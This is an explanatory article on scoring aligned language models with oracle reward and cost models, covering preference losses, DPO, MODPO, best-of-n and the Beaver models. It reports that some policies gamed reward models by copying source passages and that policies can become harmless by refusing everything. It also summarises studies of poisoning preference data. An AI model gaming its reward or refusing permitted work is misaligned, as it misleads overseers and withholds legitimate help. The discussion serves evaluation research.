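# Scoring aligned language models with an oracle reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness

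## What an oracle reward model is and why experiments use one

After training a language model to be helpful and avoid harm, developers need to check whether the training worked. They can ask people to rate the model's answers, but many experiments use a reward model instead. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how people would rate that response. When experimenters keep the reward model fixed and treat its scores as the truth, it is called an oracle reward model, or oracle for short. Many papers call it a "gold reward model". The language model being trained or tested is called the policy.

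In a typical experiment, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, tried to make small chat models, of about 4 billion parameters, safer without making them useless. They trained on BeaverTails, a public collection in which people had compared two answers to the same risky prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They trained each starting model several times with their own method and with two rival methods, varying the weight on helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.8. Each resulting policy then answered a set of test prompts. A fixed reward model scored the answers for helpfulness, and a fixed cost model scored them for harm. A higher cost means a more harmful answer, so the researchers flipped the sign, and a cost of −4.71 became a harmlessness score of 4.71. Their main safety result is a plot of helpfulness against harmlessness, on which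 their method generally offers a better trade-off than the other two.

One example illustrates what the scores represent. A user said he was going to break an annoying man's bicycle brakes. A policy trained with one of the rival methods replied that this sounded like a great plan, while the policy trained with the new method told him not to and added that breaking someone's property is illegal. A person can rank these two answers without an oracle, but no research team has time to read most of the answers, so the oracle scores them.

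### From preference pairs to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as the better. To turn a pile of such marks into scores, researchers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

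P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance of winning, two points 88 per cent, and three points 95 per cent.

The reward model itself is normally a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its weights so as to make the following loss small, where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost:

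Loss = − average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the model scores the winner two points above the loser, that pair adds about 0.13 to the sum. A tie adds 0.69, and scoring the winner two points below the loser adds 2.13. Training therefore changes the model mostly in response to pairs it ranks wrongly.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score changes nothing. An average reward of 2.2 therefore means little by itself and can't be compared directly with an average from another reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) deals with this by shifting each reward model's scores so that the untrained policy averages zero. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, reports average rewards from three reward models. Their scales differ, but the same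 cleaning method scores highest in most cases. Cost models can avoid part of the problem. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds safe-or-unsafe labels to its cost model's training, which sets zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

### Three ways to optimise a policy

With reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective has two parts:

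maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the model it started from. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. To compute it, we sample responses from the trained policy and average the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. The result is zero if training has changed nothing. The coefficient β sets how much reward the policy must gain to offset a given divergence.

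Training penalises a policy for moving away from its starting model because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement. The reward model learned from a limited set of comparisons, so a policy that moves far enough may produce text that scores well but that people would dislike. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2025) describes the penalty as a guard against overoptimisation, which means pushing a reward model's score past the point where the quality people care about stops rising.

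Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The best possible policy under the objective above has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the reward, this says that r(x, y) equals β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison of two responses to one prompt that last term cancels. Researchers can therefore put the log-ratio straight into the reward model's loss:

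DPO loss = − average of log σ(β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Minimising this loss trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Chen and colleagues build their method on it, which is why "reward-free" appears in their title. The term applies only to training, since their test scores still came from reward models.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This also moves the distribution of responses away from the starting model's, by a distance that Gao and colleagues compute as log n − (n − 1)/n. The distance is 0.19 for two samples, 1.8 for sixteen, and 5.9 for a thousand, so it grows slowly while the compute required grows in proportion to n.

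The training reward model supplies the scores in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Researchers call it the proxy when they also use an oracle reward model as the ground truth.

### Why helpfulness and harmlessness get separate scores

Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a full, well-organised answer, which makes it more helpful but also more harmful than the other, which refuses and mentions the legal risks. An annotator asked only to pick the "better" response has to decide on the spot how to weigh the two qualities, and other annotators may weigh them differently. Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers mark each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then rank the pair once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They trained the reward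 model on the helpfulness rankings and the cost model on the harmlessness rankings.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, provided earlier evidence for scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they collected separate comparisons for the two qualities and found that reward models trained mainly on one performed much worse than chance on the other. A model with no information about harm would score near chance, so one that scores far below it is ranking most pairs backwards. If a helpfulness oracle were the only scorer, a policy that rightly refuses dangerous requests would score poorly. If a harm oracle were the only scorer, a policy that refuses everything, including harmless questions (over-refusal), would score well.

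Bai and colleagues found that a single reward model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons could favour helpful answers in general and polite refusals where the request was harmful. But a single score hides the rate at which the reward model trades one quality for the other. In a small experiment, reported in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) trained a model of 350 million parameters and scored it with one reward model on 50 harmful and 50 ordinary prompts. After DPO, the share of helpful answers rose from 22 to 46 per cent, while the share of harmless answers fell from 42 to 36 per cent. The combined score, the mean of the two, rose from 32 to 41. The fall in harmlessness amounts to three answers out of fifty and may well be noise, but the combined score alone would not reveal it.

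### "Oracle" is a role

A reward model is an oracle because of how an experimenter uses it, not how it is built. Berdoz and colleagues, for example, trained two reward models by the same recipe for four of their datasets. They called the one trained on the full data the oracle, and the one trained on a tenth of the data the picker, because they used it to choose among candidate responses in best-of-n. For the other two datasets, they used ready-made reward models as oracles. In one comparison they also used the oracle as the picker, so the same model chose the responses and scored them, which they acknowledge favours the baseline over their own method.

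A reward model can be called an "oracle" or "gold" model without being very accurate. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025), a paper on using small models to steer larger ones, fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model as its gold reward model for judging summaries. The paper reports a validation accuracy of 0.72, so the gold model disagreed with the reference preferences in more than a quarter of the comparisons. To remedy this, the researchers replaced the preferences in the dataset with the gold model's own. This made the experiment consistent with itself, because the gold model had now produced the labels, but it did not change how well the gold model agreed with people.

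A general language model can also serve as the oracle. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its "gold preference oracle", prompting it to choose between two responses. The model labelled 89,625 comparisons, returning a choice each time but no score. For each experiment, researchers have to establish how closely the oracle's judgments match the helpfulness or harmlessness that careful human raters would report.

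### Reasons for using one

Human labels cost money, and measuring small improvements accurately takes many of them. Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people for this reason, and because they had to repeat the measurement many times. If a new policy truly wins 52 per cent of comparisons against the old one, it takes about 2,500 judgements to put that result two standard errors away from 50 per cent. Chen and colleagues' safety plots cover three training methods, five weightings and four starting models, or 60 trained policies. At 2,500 judgements each, measuring a single quality would take 150,000 judgements.

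Researchers often want to score checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at intervals during training, as well as finished policies, to see when a gain appeared or began to reverse. A modest set of runs can leave hundreds of checkpoints. Even without checkpoints, the main results of Berdoz and colleagues comprise 120 average oracle scores, from five ways of generating text, four models and six datasets. Their human study covers one model trained on one dataset, with 502 judgements from 40 raters. If those judgements were split evenly among the four rival methods, each win rate is based on about 125 of them and has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The narrowest win, 58.7 per cent, is then a little under two standard errors above an even split.

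Experiments also use oracle reward models because their scores are repeatable. If a group publishes the name and version of an open reward model, anyone else can score the same responses and get nearly the same numbers. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, chose open scorers for this reason, noting that companies update closed models without announcing it. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for evaluation with language models as judges, documents how much the judges vary between benchmarks. The widely used benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard default to a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, while two editions of m-Arena-Hard, a multilingual benchmark, use two different versions of GPT-4o. Rerunning such a benchmark with another judge gives absolute scores that are not directly comparable with the published leaderboard. A fixed oracle removes this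 source of variation, but it also repeats the same mistakes each time it is used.

The last reason applies only to simulations. Studying how a policy exploits a faulty reward model requires knowing the true quality of each response, and human raters provide only a noisy estimate of it. If the oracle has labelled all the training data, its score is the true quality by construction, and any gap between the training reward model and the oracle is the training reward model's error. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons this way. The oracle doesn't need to agree closely with people here, as long as it behaves enough like a human rater for the findings to carry over.

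### What other evaluators cost and measure

The alternatives produce different kinds of results, so the choice depends only partly on price. *SEDATE* (2026), a study of safety across languages, uses three automatic evaluators. A cost model measures the average amount of harm, Llama Guard 3 classifies each response as safe or unsafe, and Gemini 3.6 Flash serves as an LLM judge, which is a general language model instructed to rate or compare responses.

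| Evaluator | Returns | Main cost | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | A choice or a rating | Paid time for every answer | The instructions and who the raters are |
| LLM judge | A verdict, often with reasons | A fee or computing time per comparison | The wording of the prompt, the order of the answers, the model version |
| Safety classifier | Safe or unsafe | Computing time | A fixed list of hazards |
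| Reward or cost model | A number for each response | Computing time | The preference data behind it |

Human ratings come closest to measuring the target quality, though they also depend on what the experimenters ask. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. LLM judges are the most flexible automatic option. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as a second evaluator and instructed it to put harmlessness before helpfulness, an instruction that can't be given to a finished reward model. Pant rejected GPT-4 as a judge because of rate limits, varying outputs and dependence on a company's service, even though his test had only 400 short answers. He also rejected classifiers as brittle. A classifier such as Llama Guard also doesn't measure usefulness, so it can support only claims about harmlessness.

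The clearest recent price figures come from a neighbouring field, the judging of agents that operate a computer. *OSReward* (2026) reports that judging its full test set with a small open model costs $1.36, and that this model closes most of the gap to the best commercial judges while costing 30 to 60 times less. A laboratory that runs the small model on its own machines pays only for the computing time. When a training run queries the judge at every step, a difference that large can determine which judge a laboratory can afford.

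The kinds of evaluator differ less in accuracy than in price. Zhu and colleagues compared several with human labels on 100 responses. For harmlessness, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 91 per cent of the time, their cost model 87 and Llama Guard 4 82. For helpfulness, their reward model reached 81 per cent and GPT-4o 79. With so few responses, each figure has a margin of error of several points, so their ranking is uncertain. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap between judge and classifier on 200 responses, with GPT-4o-mini at 93 per cent agreement and the older Llama Guard 2 at 84.5. In 13 of its 14 errors, the LLM judge rated an answer safe that people had marked unsafe, so a rate of harmful answers measured with it would tend to be too low.

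## Deciding what the score is meant to show

When a new training method raises a policy's average harmlessness score by one point, what the gain means depends on the oracle's role in training. If the oracle supplied the training labels, the gain means that the method learned those labels well. If people supplied the labels and the oracle played no part in training, the gain is some evidence that people would find the new answers less harmful. If the method directly optimized the oracle's score, the gain means only that the training worked.

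Because the plot would look the same in all three cases, experimenters need to choose a design before they start, and readers need to work out which one was used. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests a single method under all three designs, which makes it easy to see how the meaning of a score changes.

### Relabelling the data with the oracle

The cleanest design starts from a preference dataset and discards the human labels. The oracle scores both responses to each prompt, and the scores determine which one is labeled preferred. The experimenter trains policies on the new labels, then uses the same oracle to score their answers to new prompts. The oracle can't be wrong here, because the experiment defines a good answer as one the oracle scores highly.

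Gao and colleagues used this setup to study overoptimisation. Their oracle was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on training models to follow instructions. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on labels from the oracle. The oracle takes the place of the human labellers who would ordinarily supply a reward model's training data, but the experimenter can query it as often as the study requires.

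Scores can be turned into preference labels by a fixed rule or at random. Gao and colleagues always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, after finding that random labelling gave noisier results. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), which relabels Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, draws each label at random with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula. A response with a one-point lead always wins under the fixed rule, but wins only 73 per cent of the time under random labelling. Fixed labels don't record whether the oracle's preference was strong or slight, so Gao and colleagues had to rescale their proxies' scores afterwards. Random labels keep that information on average and look more like human ones, since people also disagree about close pairs, but some of them contradict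 the oracle's own ranking.

A fixed oracle also stays consistent between rounds of labelling. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) studies how to get the most from a limited number of labels collected in batches. If a different group of people labelled each batch, a change in results might come from the people rather than the method. The study therefore uses a reward model called PairRM for both labelling and evaluation, while acknowledging that "it is not the real ground truth". Its findings should carry over to human labels if people's preferences are about as easy to learn as PairRM's.

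### MODPO on relabelled data

Zhou and colleagues' method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), produces a family of policies, each with its own weight λ on helpfulness and 1 − λ on harmlessness, so a developer can pick the balance that suits a group of users. The older method, multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF), trains a reward model for each quality, takes the weighted sum of their scores, and runs reinforcement learning once for each weighting.

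MODPO avoids the reinforcement learning. It first learns a harmlessness reward h from the harmlessness comparisons, then trains each policy on the helpfulness comparisons with a loss close to that of DPO:

MODPO loss = − average of log σ( (β/λ) · D − ((1 − λ)/λ) · [h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)] )

y_w is the more helpful response and y_l is the less helpful one. D is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. When λ is 1, the harmlessness term vanishes, leaving ordinary DPO. When λ is 0, the formula can't be used, but the model that learned h is a policy trained only for harmlessness, so it serves as the policy for that case.

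If the more helpful of two responses leads by one point on helpfulness but trails by two on harmlessness, equal weights make its combined reward half a point lower than the other's (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5), so the ideal policy shifts towards the less helpful response. The size of the shift depends on the coefficient β. The odds in favour of the less helpful response are multiplied by e^(0.5/β), which is 148 when β is 0.1 and 2.7 when β is 0.5. Zhou and colleagues ran their experiment at both values, which let them compare methods when policies could move far from the starting model and when they had to stay close to it.

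For this experiment, the researchers took 10,000 items from BeaverTails and replaced the human preferences with labels from two oracles, both trained on the full dataset. The Beaver reward model labelled the pairs for helpfulness, and the Beaver cost model, with its sign flipped, labelled them for harmlessness. All the policies started from a reproduction of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that had also generated the responses in BeaverTails. The researchers trained policies at six weightings from 0 to 1 and tested them on about 500 items every tenth of an epoch (one epoch is one pass through the training data).

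The results appear as fronts on a plot of average helpfulness against average harmlessness. A policy lies on its method's front if no other policy from that method improves on one score without losing on the other. Methods whose fronts lie further out do better. Zhou and colleagues also plotted each score against KL divergence, since a slightly higher reward may not justify moving much further from the starting model.

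At β = 0.1, MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's, with no more divergence from the starting model. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a policy can become harmless simply by refusing, which is easy to find with reinforcement learning. At β = 0.5, MODPO had a clearer lead over MORLHF, but it also diverged a little more, which may explain some of the lead. MODPO beat two simpler extensions of DPO at both settings. Training one policy took about 4 GPU-hours with MODPO and almost 14 with MORLHF.

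### Why the comparison is fair, and to whom

Zhou and colleagues say that the oracles can fairly evaluate policies trained on the relabelled data because the same oracles provided the labels. If they had trained on the human labels and scored with the Beaver models, a policy that learned the annotators' preferences would lose points on pairs where the Beaver models' scores contradict the human labels, and a method that learned less from the data might come out ahead. Relabelling removes these contradictions from the training data.

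The methods also have the same very limited access to the oracles. Each method uses labels showing which of two responses won, never scores. MORLHF and best-of-n, which Zhou and colleagues included as another baseline, both require training separate reward models on those labels. They tried to set n so that best-of-n would move as far from the starting model as MODPO had. This gave 64 samples at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 the formula gave an impractically large number, so they used 128, which left best-of-n with a smaller divergence budget than MODPO.

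If an oracle relabelled the training data, its scores can show how well a policy learned from those labels even if the oracle is a poor judge of harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives examples in which the cost model of Dai and colleagues departs widely from expert judgement because it assigns a high cost to certain terms regardless of context. The paper proposes its own cost model, so its examples may not be typical. But if a harm oracle did have this fault, a policy trained on its labels that avoided those terms would have learned the labels correctly. If the same oracle were used in place of human judges, that avoidance would count as a safety gain that no careful reader would recognise.

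Even when the oracle defines the truth, it may still favour one of the methods. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) encountered this problem in a study of story writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They compared two kinds of language-model judge as sources of training feedback. Answer-only judges choose between two stories directly, while reasoning judges write out an argument first. The gold evaluator, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, agreed with those votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. It relabelled a set of story pairs, which were then used to train both kinds of judge. The reasoning judges reproduced its choices more accurately, but when the judges were used to train policies, the gold evaluator rated the answer-only judges' policy higher in seven of eight matched settings.

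The gold evaluator is an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family as all the judges. Raychev and colleagues suggest that it may share biases with the answer-only judges, which would explain part of those judges' advantage. They had a different, larger Qwen3 model compare stories from two of the settings. It picked the answer-only policies' stories in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to settle the question. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the best answer-only checkpoint opened with the same line. The gold evaluator rated that line highly, but a human reader might soon tire of it. Raychev and colleagues therefore limit their main claim to quality as measured by the gold evaluator.

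This is the right limit for any experiment on relabelled data, including MODPO's. Zhou and colleagues' fronts are good evidence that MODPO recovers two conflicting sets of preferences from labels about as well as reinforcement learning does, with under a third of the computation. The evidence would be equally good if the Beaver models scored harm in a peculiar way.

### Using a scorer in place of people

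To test whether the method works with real preferences, Zhou and colleagues also trained on the original BeaverTails labels. The Beaver models no longer determined which preferences were correct, so the researchers used LLM judges to compare each policy's answers with the starting model's. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, but GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness because asking GPT-4 to rate the helpfulness of answers to dangerous requests violated its content policy. The researchers told each judge to score answers from 1 to 10 on its assigned quality alone, so GPT-3.5 was supposed to give credit to an answer that addressed the question even if it was plainly harmful.

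Zhou and colleagues ran this experiment only at β = 0.1 and only for MODPO and MORLHF. The win rates formed fronts much like those from the relabelled data, and MODPO's front was better than MORLHF's. The experiment is useful because human labels contain mistakes and disagreements that an oracle's labels may lack, and MODPO worked despite them. It is weaker as a measurement because the labels, the scorers, the test prompts and the form of the score all changed between the two experiments, so any difference between the fronts would have been hard to explain. The result also depends on how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 substitute for human judges, and Zhou and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

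A held-out scorer, meaning a reward model that neither trained the policy nor labelled its data, can do the same job as an LLM judge. The reward and cost models behind Chen and colleagues' safety plots are examples. Because they accompany BeaverTails, they may have picked up the same annotators' habits as the policies did, which could inflate the scores of every policy trained on the data. Pant defended his scorer on the ground that it had learned from comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, including Anthropic's. Such training is a reason to expect the scorer to agree with people, but that agreement still has to be measured on the kind of answers the policies produce.

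Held-out scorers can disagree because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues' method usually outperforms its rivals on their plots, but a GPT-5.1 judge told to put harmlessness first preferred that method's answers in 43 to 79 per cent of comparisons, depending on the starting model, the weighting and the rival method. The lowest figure came from a setting with a heavy weight on harmlessness. Chen and colleagues explain that their policies there gave up a little harmlessness for a good deal of helpfulness, whereas the rival methods did the reverse. Both results can be correct, but the judge's is more useful to a developer who wants the safest policy, and the plots are more useful to one who wants room to choose a balance.

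### Scoring with the training reward model

Zhou and colleagues' remaining experiments concern long answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Annotators had marked irrelevant, false and missing material in earlier answers, and had also compared whole answers. Other researchers had trained reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness on these marks. MODPO and MORLHF both used those models in training, and Zhou and colleagues used them again to score the finished policies, to avoid the cost of GPT evaluation. They scored overall preference with another reward model, which they had trained for MORLHF.

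Best-of-n did far better than every other method on these scores. Zhou and colleagues left it out of the main comparison and moved its results to an appendix, calling it an "unfair oracle". "Oracle" in that phrase means a method that can see the scores in advance, not a scorer. Here, best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score and is then evaluated on that same score.

When the same scorer both chooses and grades the answers, best-of-n can raise the score without improving them. If the scorer returned random numbers that followed a bell curve, the highest of 16 would lie on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-16 would then seem to have improved the answers a great deal, even though it had chosen them at random. In the safety experiment, best-of-n did not have this advantage because it chose answers with reward models learned from the labels, and the separate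 Beaver oracles scored them.

MODPO and MORLHF don't use the scores of individual test answers, but both were trained to do well on the reward models that produce those scores. Comparing the two methods is still somewhat useful. For overall preference, MORLHF optimised its policies directly against the reward model, while MODPO learned from the human comparisons used to train that model. Any bias in the scoring for that quality would therefore favour MORLHF, yet MODPO scored higher with a similar amount of divergence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be noisier because the relevance and factuality models return only +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence. Scores from the training reward models are suitable evidence for this explanation because it concerns optimisation.

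These gains are poor evidence that the answers improved. With most of the weight on factuality or completeness, some policies learned to copy passages from the source text. A copied passage contains no invented facts and leaves little out, so it scores highly under both reward models. Someone who had asked a question would probably have preferred an actual answer to that. Zhou and colleagues report the copying, and when they extended the experiment to three qualities at once, they dropped completeness from one version because copying would satisfy both it and factuality. Detecting such inflated gains requires a scorer that was not used in training, which is why Bai and colleagues split their comparison data and trained a separate reward model on each half.

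An experiment can support the same limited claim without a reward model. For one of their tasks, writing short summaries of Reddit posts, Chen and colleagues held out 2,000 preference pairs from training and measured how much more probability the policy gave to the preferred summary than to the other. They call this a more objective measure than having a judge score new text. It is more repeatable, but it measures progress on the training objective and does not assess any summaries the policy wrote.

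### Measuring damage with a clean reward model

Researchers who study the effects of wrong labels in preference data, whether careless or malicious, need a measure of harm that those labels haven't affected. A common choice is a clean reward model, trained on the data before they were corrupted. This held-out scorer estimates only how far a policy has moved from what the intact data would have taught.

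Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, trained their oracle reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For each of 200 test prompts, they scored an answer affected by the poisoning and an unaffected one, and used the difference to measure damage. Taking the difference removes the reward scale's arbitrary zero point and cancels much of the variation in how hard the prompts are to answer safely. As a second measure, they had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the affected answers from 1 to 5.

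Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the two measures as consistent, and their figures support this for large effects. Across the 40 combinations of training data and training length in their main comparison, the correlation between the measures works out at about 0.96. The worst-affected policies had around 6 points of damage on the clean reward model and an average rating above 4 from GPT-4. The 40 results aren't independent, since many come from successive stages of the same training run, and a few badly damaged policies raise the correlation considerably.

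The clean reward model's scores match GPT-4's ratings less closely when the damage is small. In 17 of the 40 cases, the clean reward model measured less than 0.6 points of damage, and GPT-4's average ratings for those cases ranged from 1.72 to 2.45. In another case, the measured damage rose from 2.12 to 4.26 between the second and fifth epochs, while GPT-4's rating was 2.93 at both. The clean reward model can therefore distinguish a badly damaged policy from a sound one, but using it to rank two lightly damaged policies would be unwise.

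*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in which a clean reward model and a safety classifier gave opposite results. The classifier, BeaverDam-7B, checked each answer against 14 categories of harm.

| Policy | Average clean reward | Answers classed as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on intact data | 2.54 | 7.41% |
| Trained on one corrupted dataset | 2.26 | 13.65% |
| Trained on another corrupted dataset | 2.69 | 9.90% |

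Both measures show damage for the policy in the middle row. The policy in the last row had a slightly higher clean reward, but its share of harmful answers grew by a third. An average reward can rise while harmful answers become more common if many acceptable answers score a little higher and only a few more turn harmful. The policy's answers were also about a third longer than those of the policy trained on intact data, which may have affected either measure.

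The disagreement is more striking because the comparison favoured the undamaged policy. Wang and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, and the policy in the top row was optimised against the clean reward model. Other things being equal, this should have exaggerated the damage to the others. Pathmanathan and colleagues avoided the problem by training with DPO, so no policy in their study was optimised against the scorer. Wang and colleagues regard the last policy as having kept its safety training largely intact, with slightly worse results on the classifier, but the clean reward alone would have shown no damage.

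### Matching the claim to the design

An experimenter who wants to make a stronger claim than the design permits needs a different scorer, and more test prompts won't help.

| Design | Permitted claim | Forbidden claim |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle relabels the training data and later scores the policy | One method recovers the oracle's preferences from labels better than another | People would find the resulting policy more helpful or less harmful |
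| A held-out scorer stands in for people | The policy improved by this scorer's standard, which is evidence about people to the extent that the scorer agrees with them on such answers | People would prefer the policy by the same margin, or at all, if nobody has checked the scorer against them |
| The training reward model also does the scoring | Optimisation raised the score that it aimed at | The answers improved by any other standard |
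| A clean reward model scores a policy trained on corrupted data | The corruption moved the policy away from what the intact data would have taught | An unchanged average means that the policy gives no more harmful answers than before |

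## Choosing the oracle and testing it

Experimenters choosing a held-out scorer have to find out what data each candidate was trained on and where its scores are wrong. The usual candidates in safety experiments are the Beaver reward and cost models of Dai and colleagues, which Zhou and colleagues used as oracles.

### How Dai and colleagues made the Beaver models

Dai and colleagues took most of their prompts from existing collections of risky questions. For each prompt, they sampled three to six answers from the model they were training, which gave them three to fifteen pairs to compare. This model was Alpaca in the first round and a safer model descended from Alpaca in the next two. From the second round on, they also attacked their newest model and added prompts that had made it misbehave.

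A local annotation firm supplied the labels. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed a test that required 90 per cent accuracy against the researchers' answer key. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of the labels in every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90 per cent of those labels.

An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of the 14 harm categories, which include violence, child abuse and self-harm, but also lying and divisive political topics. A cost model trained on these labels may give a high cost to a political answer that other readers would call harmless, so a team with a narrower definition of harm can expect to disagree with some of its scores.

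The crowdworkers at first struggled to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, so the researchers wrote two guides with examples. Annotators then agreed with one another on 69.00 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 66.53 per cent of safety judgements. When the researchers asked for a single overall preference instead, agreement was 61.65 per cent.

Both Beaver models start from LLaMA-7B, the base model that Alpaca also comes from. The reward model learned with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, while the cost model's loss has a second term:

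Cost loss = − average of log σ(C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l)) − average of [log σ(s_w · C(x, y_w)) + log σ(s_l · C(x, y_l))]

C is the cost, and y_w is the more harmful response because it "wins" on harm. The label s is +1 for a response the annotators marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe.

The first term only ranks the two responses. The second in effect compares each of them with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. An unsafe response should have a higher cost than this imaginary one, and a safe response should have a lower cost.

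Suppose that both responses in a pair are unsafe and have costs of 3 and 1. The ranking term adds 0.13 to the loss and the second term adds 0.36, for a total of 0.49. If the model subtracted 4 from every cost, giving −1 and −3, the ranking term would still be 0.13, but the total would rise to 4.49 because both unsafe responses would now be on the safe side. The cost model's zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, whereas an ordinary reward model's zero is arbitrary because the same shift would leave its loss unchanged.

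### What the error rates mean

Each of the three rounds produced its own reward model and cost model. Dai and colleagues then trained a "unified" pair on an even mixture of data from all the rounds, so that they could score every policy by the same standard. They never trained a policy against this pair.

| Accuracy on held-out data | First round | Second round | Third round | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
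| Reward model, ranking pairs | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking pairs | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

"The Beaver cost model" can therefore mean several models, and a paper that uses one should say which. Safety classification accuracy fell by eleven points after the first round. The later answers came from policies that had already had safety training, and some of the prompts were deliberate attacks, which probably made unsafe answers harder to spot. The lower accuracy of the later rounds is more relevant to anyone scoring a well-trained policy.

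The unified reward model disagrees with the annotators on about one pair in four, and the cost model does so on three in ten. Some of these disagreements come from errors in the labels. Two annotators agreed on helpfulness about 69 per cent of the time, which is the rate expected if each independently matched the majority view 81 per cent of the time. A perfect predictor of the majority view would then match a single annotator's label only 81 per cent of the time. The same reasoning gives a ceiling of about 79 per cent for harm. The calculation is rough, since some pairs are much harder than others, but it suggests comparing the models' accuracies with about 80 per cent rather than 100.

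Such error rates are too high to judge a single pair of answers reliably, but an average over many prompts can still show which policy is better. Suppose policy A gives the better answer to 60 per cent of prompts, and the oracle picks the better answer 74 per cent of the time, whichever policy wrote it. The oracle will then favour A on about 55 per cent of prompts (0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 0.26). A's lead shrinks by about half, but A remains ahead. An experimenter would need about 430 prompts to put that lead two standard errors above an even split, compared with 100 for a perfect oracle, but scoring the extra prompts with a reward model takes little compute.

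The arithmetic changes if the errors all favour one side. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the oracle is again right on 74 per cent of pairs, but all its mistakes favour A. A then appears to win 76 per cent of comparisons, and adding more prompts only makes this false result look more certain. A published accuracy is therefore not enough to show whether an oracle is usable, since another oracle with the same accuracy could be misleading.

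Errors in safety classification can greatly inflate the measured rate of unsafe answers when such answers are rare. Suppose a cost model misclassifies safe and unsafe answers equally often, 14.17 per cent of the time. If training cut a policy's unsafe answers from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the share classified as unsafe would fall from about 21 per cent to 16 per cent. About nine in ten of the answers still classified as unsafe would be false alarms. The two policies would still be ranked correctly, but 16 per cent would be a poor estimate of how often the trained policy causes harm.

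### Results on RewardBench

Dai and colleagues tested their models on answers from their own policies, labelled by their own annotators. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced an outside benchmark, RewardBench, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Each item has a prompt, a response that people have verified as better, and a worse response. A reward model passes the item if it scores the better response higher, so guessing earns 50 per cent.

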